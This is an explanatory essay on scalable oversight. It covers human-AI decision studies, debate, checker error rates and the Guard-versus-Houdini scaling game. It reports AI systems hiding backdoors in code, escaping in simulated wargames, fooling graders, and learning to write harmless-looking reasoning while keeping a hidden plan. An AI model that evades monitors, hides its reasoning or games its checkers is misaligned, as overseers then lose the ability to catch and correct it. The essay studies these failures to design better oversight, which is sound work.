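
Overseers who approve individual actions, doctors who review a model's diagnosis, and models that audit another model's code all have to tell good work from bad. As the system they judge becomes more capable than they are, their judgments may become less useful or start to make the results worse.

### When people improve an AI's answers

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In nearly all the combinations, a person saw the AI's suggestion and made the final decision. The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations.

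| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Team compared with the better partner | −0.23 |
| The same, when people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

When people were better at the task than the AI, the two together outperformed either one alone, but when the AI was better, letting a person decide led to worse results than the AI achieved by itself.

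Vaccaro and colleagues describe two experiments that used the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always accepting its answers. In the other, people classified pictures of birds. They were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

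The experiments varied widely, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most of them tested simple classifiers that predate current language models. They also gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that only 10 of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis included conditions that gave participants the right answer after each case. Where people saw the AI's explanations but never the right answers, teams did 0.31 worse than the better partner. Where they saw both, teams did 0.30 better, although the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero. No experiment varied the feedback directly, so something else may explain the difference. If feedback is the cause, people overseeing superhuman work would miss out on this benefit, because nobody can supply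 the right answers.

### Doctors with newer models

Medical studies with language models mostly show the same pattern. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* recounts a 2024 trial in which access to GPT-4 barely improved doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone did much better. *From Tool to Teammate* tested a version of GPT designed to compare its opinion with the clinician's and comment on disagreements. *RareLens* (2026) tested a model for rare diseases and counted only cases handled correctly from start to finish. In Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues' *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), students used GPT-4o to diagnose diseases that affect the joints and other organs.

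| Study | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 trial, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% |
| *RareLens* | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |
| Roemer and colleagues | 32.4% | 77.5% | 71.6% |

The two figures for *From Tool to Teammate* are clinicians' scores when they gave their opinion before the AI and when they gave it after. Neither differed significantly from the AI's own score.

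The students' lead over the model, which makes them look like an exception, comes from one of the three cases. On the other two, the model gave the right diagnosis 67 times out of 68, and the students who consulted it were right 61 times. The third case was a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. The model usually suggested a form of arthritis that begins in childhood, and was right only 18% of the time. The students corrected many of its mistakes, but consulting it still lowered the share of them with the right diagnosis from 74% to 53%.

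Experienced doctors also have trouble combining their knowledge with a model's. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, asked 101 general physicians to write treatment plans for cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Doctors who could use GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than doctors without AI, but their plans scored below those of leading models working alone. The doctors knew things the model had missed, but they often left out good recommendations it had given them. Adding all of the model's suggestions to the doctors' plans would have produced higher scores than either the plans or the model's advice alone.

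Judges who defer too readily to an AI system are a safety problem when the system is faulty. *From model failure to system harm* describes a study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians which parts of an image had influenced the AI did not significantly reduce this loss.

### People questioning a model they can't trust

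Researchers can study oversight of a more capable system today by choosing a task on which the model is better than the participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers then judge the results against the experts' answers. This design is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the participants and that of the experts.

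In its 2022 study, Anthropic tried a simple version, letting people chat with a 52-billion-parameter model before answering multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from specialised exams. Others had a five-minute time limit and were about short stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
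| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Teams of a person and a model did much better than either did alone, even though the model was better than the people. But the results come from only four people per task, after the researchers excluded one person from each group who did better alone than the model. The participants also saw the right answer after each question.

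*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the conversations and suggests a less encouraging explanation for the exam results. People did best when they didn't consult the model, and longer conversations more often ended in a wrong answer. Participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

A rough calculation shows that this could account for the whole gain. Suppose people know some answers and guess among four options otherwise. To score 57.2% alone, they must know about 43% of the answers. When asked directly, the model also scored 57.2%. If it does equally well on the questions people don't know, the team's score should be

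0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 75.6%,

almost exactly the 75.4% that the teams achieved. The close match is partly luck, but it means that people need not have caught a single mistake on a question they couldn't answer themselves. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same strategy would add only about two points.

The strategy can't explain the results on the story questions, because participants had no time to read the stories and so rarely knew the answers. Many asked the model for a quotation and then searched the text for it. They didn't have time to find the passage themselves, but they could check that it was there and matched the model's claim.

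People were still too confident. When the participants' combined answers had the maximum confidence of 99%, they were right 81% of the time on exam questions and 88% on stories.

### Research that made people more confident in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran a larger test with 106 freelancers, who answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasons, and researched online for about 20 minutes before deciding. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half of them also got a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

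The list did not help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 itself was right 75% of the time, so participants did no better after hours of research than they would have by accepting its answers.

When the model was wrong, doing research made people more confident in its answer on average. Many treated a lack of contradicting evidence as support for the answer. One wrote that because they found nothing to dispute the answer, they could only conclude that the AI was correct. Experts judged that only 39% of the research questions GPT-4 had written for its wrong answers would help a non-expert find the truth.

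The participants were not experts, and the model was old. Recchia and colleagues also caution that the result is weak evidence about more elaborate methods. But it does show that a judge needs more than time and access to information, and that someone who already trusts a system may look for confirmation when they are supposed to look for errors.

### Knowing that something is wrong and knowing what

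A judge can also reject bad work for the wrong reason. To measure this, *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) compiles correct and flawed solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other fields, with experts' notes on what was wrong. Models had to say whether each solution was flawed and, if so, identify the error. The table shows how often the best model and the experts identified the error.

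| Material | Best model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 80% | 34% |
| Sentences about surgery | 82% | 85% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| Bad arguments for a correct verdict on a program | 40% | 26% |

The medical figure comes from one clinician, while the surgery figure comes from a majority vote of three. The gap between models and the best human judgment in medicine may therefore be smaller than it looks. Another model decided whether each description matched the experts' notes.

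The last row of the table is the most worrying for oversight. Each argument in it reached the right conclusion about whether a program worked, but for a bad reason, like the solution with "2 days in a day" that reached the right number of masks. People and models usually failed to identify the flaw. A judge who decides whether the reasoning is sound by checking the conclusion will approve such arguments.

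Some models were good at noticing flaws but much worse at explaining them. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o told flawed solutions from correct ones about as well as Claude Opus 4 but less often found the actual error, so scoring only their verdicts would have made them look like equally good judges.

### Turning one hard judgment into several easy ones

People in the story experiment could check a quotation more easily than a whole answer. Several oversight methods also give the judge something smaller to check. In critique, a model points out a possible flaw, and the judge checks that point instead of searching the whole work. In debate, two models argue for different answers, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

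Suppose a model adds up 1,024 receipts and reports a wrong total. A judge who can't add them all up asks the model for the total of each half. If the two halves add up to the reported total, at least one of them must be wrong too. A second model identifies a wrong half, and the judge asks for the totals of its two halves. After ten rounds only one receipt is left, and the judge can read it. The judge has added ten pairs of numbers and read one receipt. A million receipts would take only ten more rounds.

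This works because each false claim depends on a smaller false claim that the second model can find. A legal opinion or a research plan may not divide into smaller claims this way. The judge may also be unable to follow even the smallest step, or the two models may cooperate to deceive the judge. Critique has a similar weakness, since a model can invent a convincing flaw in sound work.

Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that debate made judges more accurate than a single adviser did. But those advisers usually had to argue for a randomly chosen answer, so a judge who always believed them would be right only half the time. A real model normally argues for the answer it thinks is right. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia and colleagues say they know of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges more than advice from a leading model that could choose its own answer.

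Their own small test of debate was inconclusive. They gave 192 people difficult questions and let them chat with GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model. Those who also read one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, which didn't differ significantly from the model's score. The arguments may have reduced the accuracy people lost relative to the model, but the two sides didn't reply to each other, so they never narrowed the dispute to a step the judge could check.

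### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how quickly oversight weakens as the gap in ability grows. They treat it as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch bad behaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to escape detection. Many pairs of models play, and the results give each model one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. The Guard's chance of winning is

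1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

where H is the Houdini's rating and G the Guard's. With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins 1 time in 11, or about 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues use ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' replies. They expect a model's game rating to stay flat while its general ability is too low for it to play the game at all, then rise in a straight line as general ability increases, and finally level off once the model plays as well as anyone can.

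In one counting game, two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a running total, and the one who reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, since the opponent must leave a total between 17 and 20. By the same reasoning, a player who reaches 11, 6 or 1 can also always win. A model that can't follow the rules loses, a better one finds part of the strategy, and once a model knows the whole strategy, further intelligence makes no difference. When models wrote programs to play this game, their ratings roughly followed this pattern.

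The slope of the middle part matters most for oversight. If general ability raises the Guard's rating faster than the Houdini's, improving both models by the same amount favours the Guard. Engels and colleagues found very different slopes in four games. The last column gives their estimate of how often oversight succeeds when the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success |
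|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers discuss who among them is secretly the killer | Helps both, and the Guard more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two models is defending the right answer | Helps the Guard only | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden malfunction in a program | Helps the Houdini much more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Helps the Guard only | 9.4% |

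Debate is less successful than it looks, because a judge who guesses at random will be right half the time. At this gap, the judge does less than two percentage points better than that. In the other games, random play almost never wins.

In the backdoor game, the hidden malfunction also had to work, and the program still had to pass its normal tests. More capable Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Among working backdoors, those from stronger Houdinis were no more likely to escape notice. That is somewhat reassuring about the models tested, but most of these backdoors were simple enough for a person to spot.

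All four success rates are predictions from straight lines fitted to the ratings, and they may be fairly inaccurate. Even the strongest Houdinis won only about half of their actual backdoor games against the weakest Guards, which is hard to reconcile with a predicted 90% win rate unless those players were much less than 400 points apart. The models were also instructed to deceive, and a model with its own reasons to deceive may behave differently.

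### Chains of overseers

Instead of having a weak model oversee a very strong one directly, developers could have it oversee a slightly stronger model. If that succeeds, they trust the second model to oversee a third, and so on. Each step is easier than overseeing the strongest model directly, but the process fails if any step fails. The predictions already assume the best available number of overseers.

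Suppose the strongest system is 800 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability, and game ratings rise one point for each point of general ability. The table applies the formula to two games, one in which a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability and one in which neither side has an advantage.

| Links in the chain | Success when the game favours the Guard | Success when it favours neither |
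|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

With four links in the first game, each Guard wins 76% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds 33% of the time (0.76⁴). More links make each step safer but add more chances to fail. In the second game, even a Guard as capable as its opponent wins only half the time, so extra links lower the chain's chance of success. Engels and colleagues prove that a single link is best in that case.

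A chain therefore can't make oversight succeed when the game favours the system being overseen. It can help a great deal when checking is easier than evading the check, but in the four games studied, the success rate generally fell as the strongest system improved, even with the best number of links. The calculation also assumes that the links fail independently and that a model that passes one check will be an honest Guard at the next. If an early Guard misses a deceptive model, the rest of the chain depends on that model.

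Oversight also has to work repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds 99% of the time and any failure is permanent, the chance of getting through 100 attempts without a failure is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

### Specialists who only rule answers out

Some problems are too broad for any one expert. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still know that the heart is not the cause. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show how to measure a model's accuracy from such partial judgments. For each multiple-choice question, they pick one option at random and ask the relevant specialist whether it is correct. A "no" rules out that option without revealing the correct answer.

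Suppose specialists rule out one of four options on each of 1,000 questions, and the model chose the ruled-out option 100 times. Each question has three wrong options, so a wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being the one ruled out. The 100 detected errors therefore suggest about 300 errors in all, and an accuracy of 70%. In general, the estimate is

(K − 1)q − (K − 2),

where K is the number of options and q is the share of questions on which the model avoided the ruled-out one. Here that is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

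The method needs more labels than an ordinary answer key to be equally precise, by a factor of

1 + (K − 2)/A,

where A is the model's accuracy. With four options and 70% accuracy, that is about 3.9 times as many. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, it is 71 times as many. Given enough labels to make up for this, the estimates on five tests came within about 2 to 4 points of the score from the full answer key. Yin and colleagues also used the labels to guide an automatic search for better ways to organise AI agents, and the resulting systems outperformed hand-designed ones on three tests.

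The specialists' judgments can still be useful when the model is better than each of them at the whole task. But each specialist must be reliable in their own field, and Yin and colleagues did not test this with people. They generated the "no" answers from answer keys.

Mistakes by specialists also matter more as the model improves. Suppose a model is right on 950 of 1,000 questions, but specialists wrongly rule out the correct option on 20. The model will have chosen that option on about 19 of them, and those answers will be counted as errors. The specialists also detect about 16 real errors, making 35 apparent errors in total. Using the formula, that becomes an estimate of about 106 errors. The model's estimated accuracy is then 89% instead of 95%, although only 2% of the labels were wrong.

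### AI judges that may favour their own work

When people can't judge the work, developers can have another model grade it, but Wu and colleagues caution that a model grader may favour its own answers or answers in its own style.

A judge with this bias would be less able to recognise work better than its own. Training a learner on the judge's scores would reward it for resembling the judge, which could keep it near the judge's level even after it had found something better.

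Clear criteria leave less room for this bias. Wu and colleagues had a model grade treatment plans by comparing each one with a list of actions that specialists had already rated as helpful or harmful. Its grades agreed closely with physicians' grades. The researchers also tried graders from different companies, and Claude and Gemini still gave OpenAI's models the highest marks.

In the same study, teams of models from several companies that checked each other's work wrote safer treatment plans than teams in which one company's models reviewed their own work, probably because models from different companies make different mistakes. But adding a reviewer did not always help, and the gains depended on having a strong model make the final revision. Wu and colleagues warn that combining models without regard to their order or relative strength can make the advice worse.

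## What the cases share, where they differ, and what follows for designing oversight

| Case | The teacher's job | Was the learner ahead? | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People learning from worked examples | Show correct steps | No | Full reversal | The examples repeat what the learner knows |
| Detailed prompts | Give rules, examples or plans | Rarely | Mostly partial reversal | The guidance is redundant or doesn't fit the problem |
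| Copying a teacher's moves | Score each token by the teacher's own preferences | Yes, late in training | Full reversal, or a ceiling if the scores keep a heavy weight | Training pulls the learner toward worse choices |
| Graders of mathematical steps | Judge whether each step is right | In some tests | Partial reversal, compared with majority voting | The grader misses the errors that remain |
| Weak labels for strong models | Supply answers to train on | Yes | Usually none | The learner copies only some of the mistakes |
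| Approval of single actions | Forecast how useful an action will be | Not tested | A ceiling in theory | The overseer rejects good plans it can't appreciate |
| Weaker judges of stronger systems | Accept, correct or reject work | Often | Full reversal when people have the final say | Judges miss errors and overrule right answers |

The result depends at least as much on the teacher's job, and on how the guidance does harm, as on whether the learner has surpassed the teacher. Examples from people who knew far more about circuits still held the apprentices back, while weak labels helped models that were 27 points ahead of their teacher.

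Redundant guidance can do harm at any teacher-learner gap, and the remedy is to remove it.

A teacher can pull a learner toward worse choices only when the learner is better than the teacher at some particular choice and a training signal or instruction overrides the learner's judgment. Giving the teacher less weight, or using it only for the choices it makes better than the learner, can prevent this harm while keeping the teacher.

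Errors that a checker misses are harder to notice. A learner that trains against the checker stops making mistakes the checker can detect, so a larger share of its remaining mistakes are ones the checker can't detect. Performance may keep improving while this happens. Removing the checker doesn't help, because the errors are still there.

### A small model of copying and checking

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A learner takes the right step with probability p, and its teacher would take it with probability q. Fully copying the teacher moves the learner from p to q, so it helps only while q is greater than p. If p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, copying makes the learner less accurate.

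Now suppose the teacher checks steps instead. It passes a right step with probability s and a wrong one with probability f, and the learner tries again after each rejection. The share of passed steps that are right is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

This is greater than p whenever s is greater than f, because right steps then pass more often than steps in general. The formula doesn't include q, the teacher's own success rate. The table shows what happens to 1,000 attempted steps, of which 900 are right.

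| Checker | Right steps passed | Wrong steps passed | Share of passed steps that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 90.0% |
| s = 0.8, f = 0.5 | 720 | 50 | 93.5% |
| s = 0.8, f = 0.85 | 720 | 85 | 89.4% |

Small differences at each step add up over a long task. If ten steps all have to be right, the learner succeeds 35% of the time alone, 51% with the better checker, 33% with the worse one, and 11% if it copies its teacher.

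Training can raise f even if the checker stays the same and the learner doesn't try to deceive it. Suppose half the learner's wrong steps are slips that the checker always catches, and half are subtle errors that it always passes, so f is 0.5. Training removes the slips, which raises the learner's accuracy to 95%. The checker passes every remaining error, so f is now 1. Filtering the learner's work then lowers its accuracy to 93.8%, because the checker still rejects a fifth of the right steps but no longer stops any wrong ones.

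The comparison between s and f also matters when the checker's verdicts are the reward in reinforcement learning. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified learner that if s exceeds f, training drives out wrong solutions, and a noisy checker only slows this down. If f exceeds s, wrong solutions take over. They also corrupted the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model that was learning to write Python, and its accuracy on new problems rose or fell as predicted. Training drives out wrong solutions only while s stays above f, and Rad and colleagues note that both rates can drift during training.

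### How often real checkers pass wrong work

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured both rates for 15 models that solved problems and judged one another's solutions. A Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics solutions from a small Llama model, but 83% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger one. The weak models tended to contradict themselves, while the strong ones more often made one early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it, which is harder to spot.

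Suppose this checker passes 95% of right solutions and the solver is right 90% of the time. Checking would then raise accuracy to 96.4% if f were 0.32, but only to 91.2% if f were 0.83.

Harder problems cause a different failure, in which checkers reject more right answers. Checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and their own solution is more likely to be wrong when the problem is hard. On hard verbal reasoning problems, the checkers did worse than chance, so f exceeded s. Oversight of advanced systems will involve both strong learners and hard problems, and each weakens a checker.

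### What the model leaves out

Using a single p and q assumes that every decision is equally difficult. But a learner can be better than its teacher at one decision and worse at the next, and then copying the teacher can raise the learner's success above the teacher's before lowering it to the teacher's level. *Beyond the Teacher* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a task that requires two correct decisions. The teacher gets each one right 83% of the time, so it succeeds on 69% of attempts. The learner starts at 99% on one decision and 10% on the other, so it succeeds on 10% of attempts. If training improves the weak decision faster than it worsens the strong one, the learner's success rises to 82% and then falls to the teacher's 69%.

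A real model followed nearly the same path. A small Gemma model, learning household tasks from a larger model's scores without an outcome reward, rose from 16.5% to 82.8%, then fell to 73.7%, while its teacher scored 68.9%. In one episode from a similar run with Qwen models, the learner was very unlikely to go to the microwave to heat an apple, and the teacher corrected this. But the teacher gave the next correct move, heating the apple, a probability of only 0.08, which pulled the learner's own probability down from 0.82 to 0.58. Researchers who measure a learner's ceiling only at the end of training can therefore miss a better version from earlier in training.

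A teacher's success rate also doesn't measure how well it teaches. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026), a teacher given extra reinforcement learning improved its learners even when it could solve none of the training problems. Another teacher, given the same kind of training as the learner, didn't help even on problems it always solved. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that the highest-scoring teacher in one comparison was the least effective, and suggests that a good teacher favours right attempts over wrong ones among those the learner makes. These results show that q alone is a poor way to choose a teacher, but not that copying worse moves is harmless.

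The model also leaves out the resources needed to try again, and it assumes that steps are independent and that all errors are equally serious. The last assumption matters most for safety.

### When to withdraw a teacher

Developers should measure the teacher-learner gap separately for each kind of task. Huang and colleagues withdraw the teacher when the learner's average success reaches the teacher's, but an average can hide large differences between tasks. In Zhong and colleagues' Gemma run, success at examining objects under a lamp peaked at 74% after 15 updates and then fell to 28%. Success at heating and cooling things peaked after 30 updates and held, so no single withdrawal point would suit both kinds of task.

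Strong disagreement between teacher and learner also doesn't show which of them is right. *Teacher-Student Gaps Are Not Enough* (2026) replaced a learner's actions with its teacher's and let the learner finish the task. Where the two disagreed most, the teacher's action hurt more often than it helped in online shopping, but the reverse was true in science experiments.

A more direct method is to test the teacher. In AllSpark Team's *Verify Before You Distill* (2026), the teacher attempts each training problem three times. If it succeeds at least twice, the learner trains on the teacher's scores; otherwise, the learner trains on the outcome reward. This method beat ordinary copying in mathematics, code and instruction following, for learners of two sizes. The teacher's confidence would have been a poor substitute for the test, because on programming problems that the teacher usually got wrong,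 its most confident answer was wrong 84% of the time.

Zhong and colleagues adjust supervision for each choice the learner makes. If an attempt succeeded, they stop the teacher from discouraging any move in it that the learner favours more than the teacher does, and they keep the probability of such moves from falling too low. The teacher still guides everything else. In all six combinations of model and task, the learner's final performance was better than its peak under ordinary copying.

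When designers have to remove a teacher, they should drop its demonstrations before its checks. A teacher that is right 80% of the time can demonstrate little to a learner that is right 90% of the time, but it can still usefully check that learner's work if s exceeds f. Its demonstrations may also still have some use. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) has the learner follow the difference between a better and a worse small model, so that it moves in the direction of improvement without aiming for the small models' level.

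Designers should remove step feedback only where a sound check on the outcome can replace it. Huang and colleagues could stop using their teachers because the simulation recorded whether the task was done. For mathematics, *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) recommends formal proof checkers because such a checker "cannot be flattered". A matching final answer is weaker evidence, as the mask problem showed. Software tests can also be weak evidence. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training with tests that accepted some wrong programs. Average performance stayed within the limit the researchers had set in advance, yet close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. These bugs were concentrated in tasks the researchers could have identified beforehand, so an audit by task would have found the bugs that the average hid.

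### Testing the checker on current errors

A checker's score on earlier learners' mistakes can be a poor predictor of how well it will check newer learners. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent olympiad problems. The 72-billion-parameter grader that Feng and colleagues used to choose among answers had scored 78.3 at finding the first error in older, mostly easier solutions, but it scored 37.3 on the new ones.

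Pandit and colleagues also report each checker's average accuracy on right and wrong steps, weighting the two equally. Doubling that average and subtracting 1 gives s − f, which determines whether a checker helps.

| Checker | Average accuracy | s − f |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | +0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.8% | +0.12 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 38.5% | −0.23 |

Judging by its scores, the Qwen grader passed about 90% of right steps and 78% of wrong ones. Using it as a filter would raise the share of right steps from 58% to 61%. The Skywork grader would lower that share, though a different pass mark might help. GPT-5 had written some of the solutions it judged, so its figure may not carry over to other models' work. Newer checkers will probably do better on these solutions, but newer learners will also make different mistakes.

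One answer is to retrain the checker as the learner improves. DeepSeek gave up on step graders while developing R1, but later used this approach with a checker for whole proofs, described in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). The checker looks for flaws in each new proof many times, and further runs test whether the flaws it reports are real. If enough reports of the most serious flaws hold up, the proof gets a low mark. If no reported flaws hold up, it gets full marks. Unclear cases are sent to experts or dropped from the data. The checker then trains on these marks, and the learner trains on the marks the checker gives. Without the extra test, the checker could earn full reward for giving a bad proof the right mark while inventing the flaw.

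In the last two rounds, people didn't need to mark any proofs. The final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the top human score was 90. But if every run of the checker misses a flaw, the proof gets full marks and the checker learns to approve others like it. Occasional marking by people or methods that don't miss the same flaws can catch this. Where a formal proof checker applies, it is the best option.

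### Checks that exist for safety

A check can lower accuracy and still be worth keeping. With s = 0.8 and f = 0.5, the checker in the model rejects 180 right steps to stop 50 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if letting a wrong step through does more than 3.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. With f = 0.85, it stops only 15 wrong steps, so the harm must be more than 12 times as great. An arithmetic error may not be 12 times as bad as a delay, but deleting a hospital's records is far worse than that.

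People should therefore judge a safety check by the harm it prevents. MONA's loan agent scored lower only because it ignored nationality, so developers who kept only the checks that raised the score would have dropped MONA. This doesn't justify keeping a check that stops nothing dangerous, so developers should also test each check against the current system's worst behaviour.

Developers should also read a model's reasoning without rewarding the model for it. Reasoning can reveal a plan that the finished work hides, such as a plan to break a promise because the grader only runs tests. If training rewards reasoning that looks harmless, the model can learn to write harmless-looking reasoning and keep the plan. In the formal model, rewarding the reasoning pushes f up, while reading it keeps f down. For the same reason, it also helps to keep one grader out of training altogether. Agrawal and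 colleagues discovered how badly their learner had fooled its grader only because they had a second grader that the learner had never trained on.

Process supervision seems to conflict with this advice because it rewards steps. The conflict goes away if rewards apply only to work the model submits, such as a proof or a list of proposed actions, and not to its separate thinking. Training on the submitted work may still affect the thinking indirectly, so the separation reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

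### Where to put a few checks in a long chain

People can't check every step of a task with hundreds of steps. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) treats a chain of reasoning like a production line with inspections and works out where to place a limited number of checks.

The result at the end of a chain carries little information about the early steps, because later steps blur the difference between a good start and a bad one. If each step preserves at most a share η of the statistical signal, at most η^d remains after d steps, and the number of attempts needed to detect an early fault grows in proportion to 1/η^d. When η is 0.9, no more than 12% of the signal survives 20 steps. In one of Emadi's examples, a million attempts are enough to detect faults up to about 110 steps before the end if η is 0.9, but only up to 32 steps if η is 0.7.

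Having a model attempt the same problem repeatedly doesn't help much, because it tends to make the same mistakes each time. In Emadi's test on school arithmetic, 16 attempts at a problem were worth about two independent ones.

A check partway through the chain shortens the distance the signal has to travel. The hardest step to assess is then the first step in the longest unchecked stretch, so evenly spaced checks work best if every step degrades the signal equally. The table compares four ways to place three checks in a 20-step chain, with η = 0.9.

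| Checks after steps | Longest stretch | Signal left from its first step | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10 and 15 | 5 | 59% | 0.41 |
| 2, 13 and 14 (random) | 11 | 31% | 0.69 |
| 2, 4 and 6 | 14 | 23% | 0.77 |
| 14, 16 and 18 | 14 | 23% | 0.77 |

In every row, the error equals one minus the remaining signal, so the comparison restates the theory and doesn't test it independently. Emadi tested the placement of checks only on synthetic chains, not on language models.

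Checks should be closer together where steps blur the signal more. Each check should come as late as possible while the first step after the previous check can still be assessed. In an example with 50 steps, the first 11 each preserve 60% of the signal and the rest each preserve 95%. One check is enough, and this rule puts it after step 16. A check at the midpoint would come too late to assess the earliest steps.

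Error-prone checks also have to be closer together, because they lose some of the signal themselves. This may matter more toward the end of a chain. *Less is More* (2026) found that a teacher solved 65% of problems by itself, but only 52% when it had to continue from the first 300 tokens of a learner's attempt. If the learner's earlier work influences checkers in a similar way, late checks will be less reliable than early ones.

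Emadi's theory is about using many attempts to learn which step tends to go wrong. But a safety check has to stop the attempt in progress, so one belongs before every irreversible action, such as sending money or deleting files. Spacing the remaining checks evenly is a sensible default.

### The case against the classroom analogy

The resemblance between students and models may be a coincidence. Step-by-step supervision can help both at first and hurt them later, but the reasons look unrelated. Cognitive load theory attributes the reversal in students to the limits of human working memory, while the full reversal in models that copy a teacher can be explained without psychology. In the training that Zhong and colleagues studied, the push against a move equals the learner's probability of making it minus the teacher's, even if the move works. A model also can't skip an update to its own weights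 the way an advanced student can skip a tedious example.

The reversal in models also depends on settings that have no equivalent in a classroom. A permanent teacher held learners at a ceiling when its scores were weighted heavily, but not when they were weighted lightly. This suggests that the reversal is not a general law about learners and guidance.

The analogy also leads to poor predictions. Strong models usually gained from weak labels. But students stop benefiting from correct examples while their teachers are still far ahead of them, which suggests that a model far ahead of an often-wrong teacher should do very badly.

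Defenders of the analogy can point out that worked examples in prompts harmed reasoning models much as worked examples had harmed the apprentices. Researchers also got a good question from the analogy, since few people would otherwise think to test the same guidance on learners of different ability. But its usefulness in raising questions doesn't mean it should guide policy.

Basing AI oversight policy on the analogy with teaching could be dangerous. Teachers learn from the expertise reversal effect to step back as students improve, and a student who has mastered circuits is safer to leave alone than a beginner. But a more capable AI system can do more damage, and its mistakes are harder to see, so the same rule would remove supervision when it was most needed.
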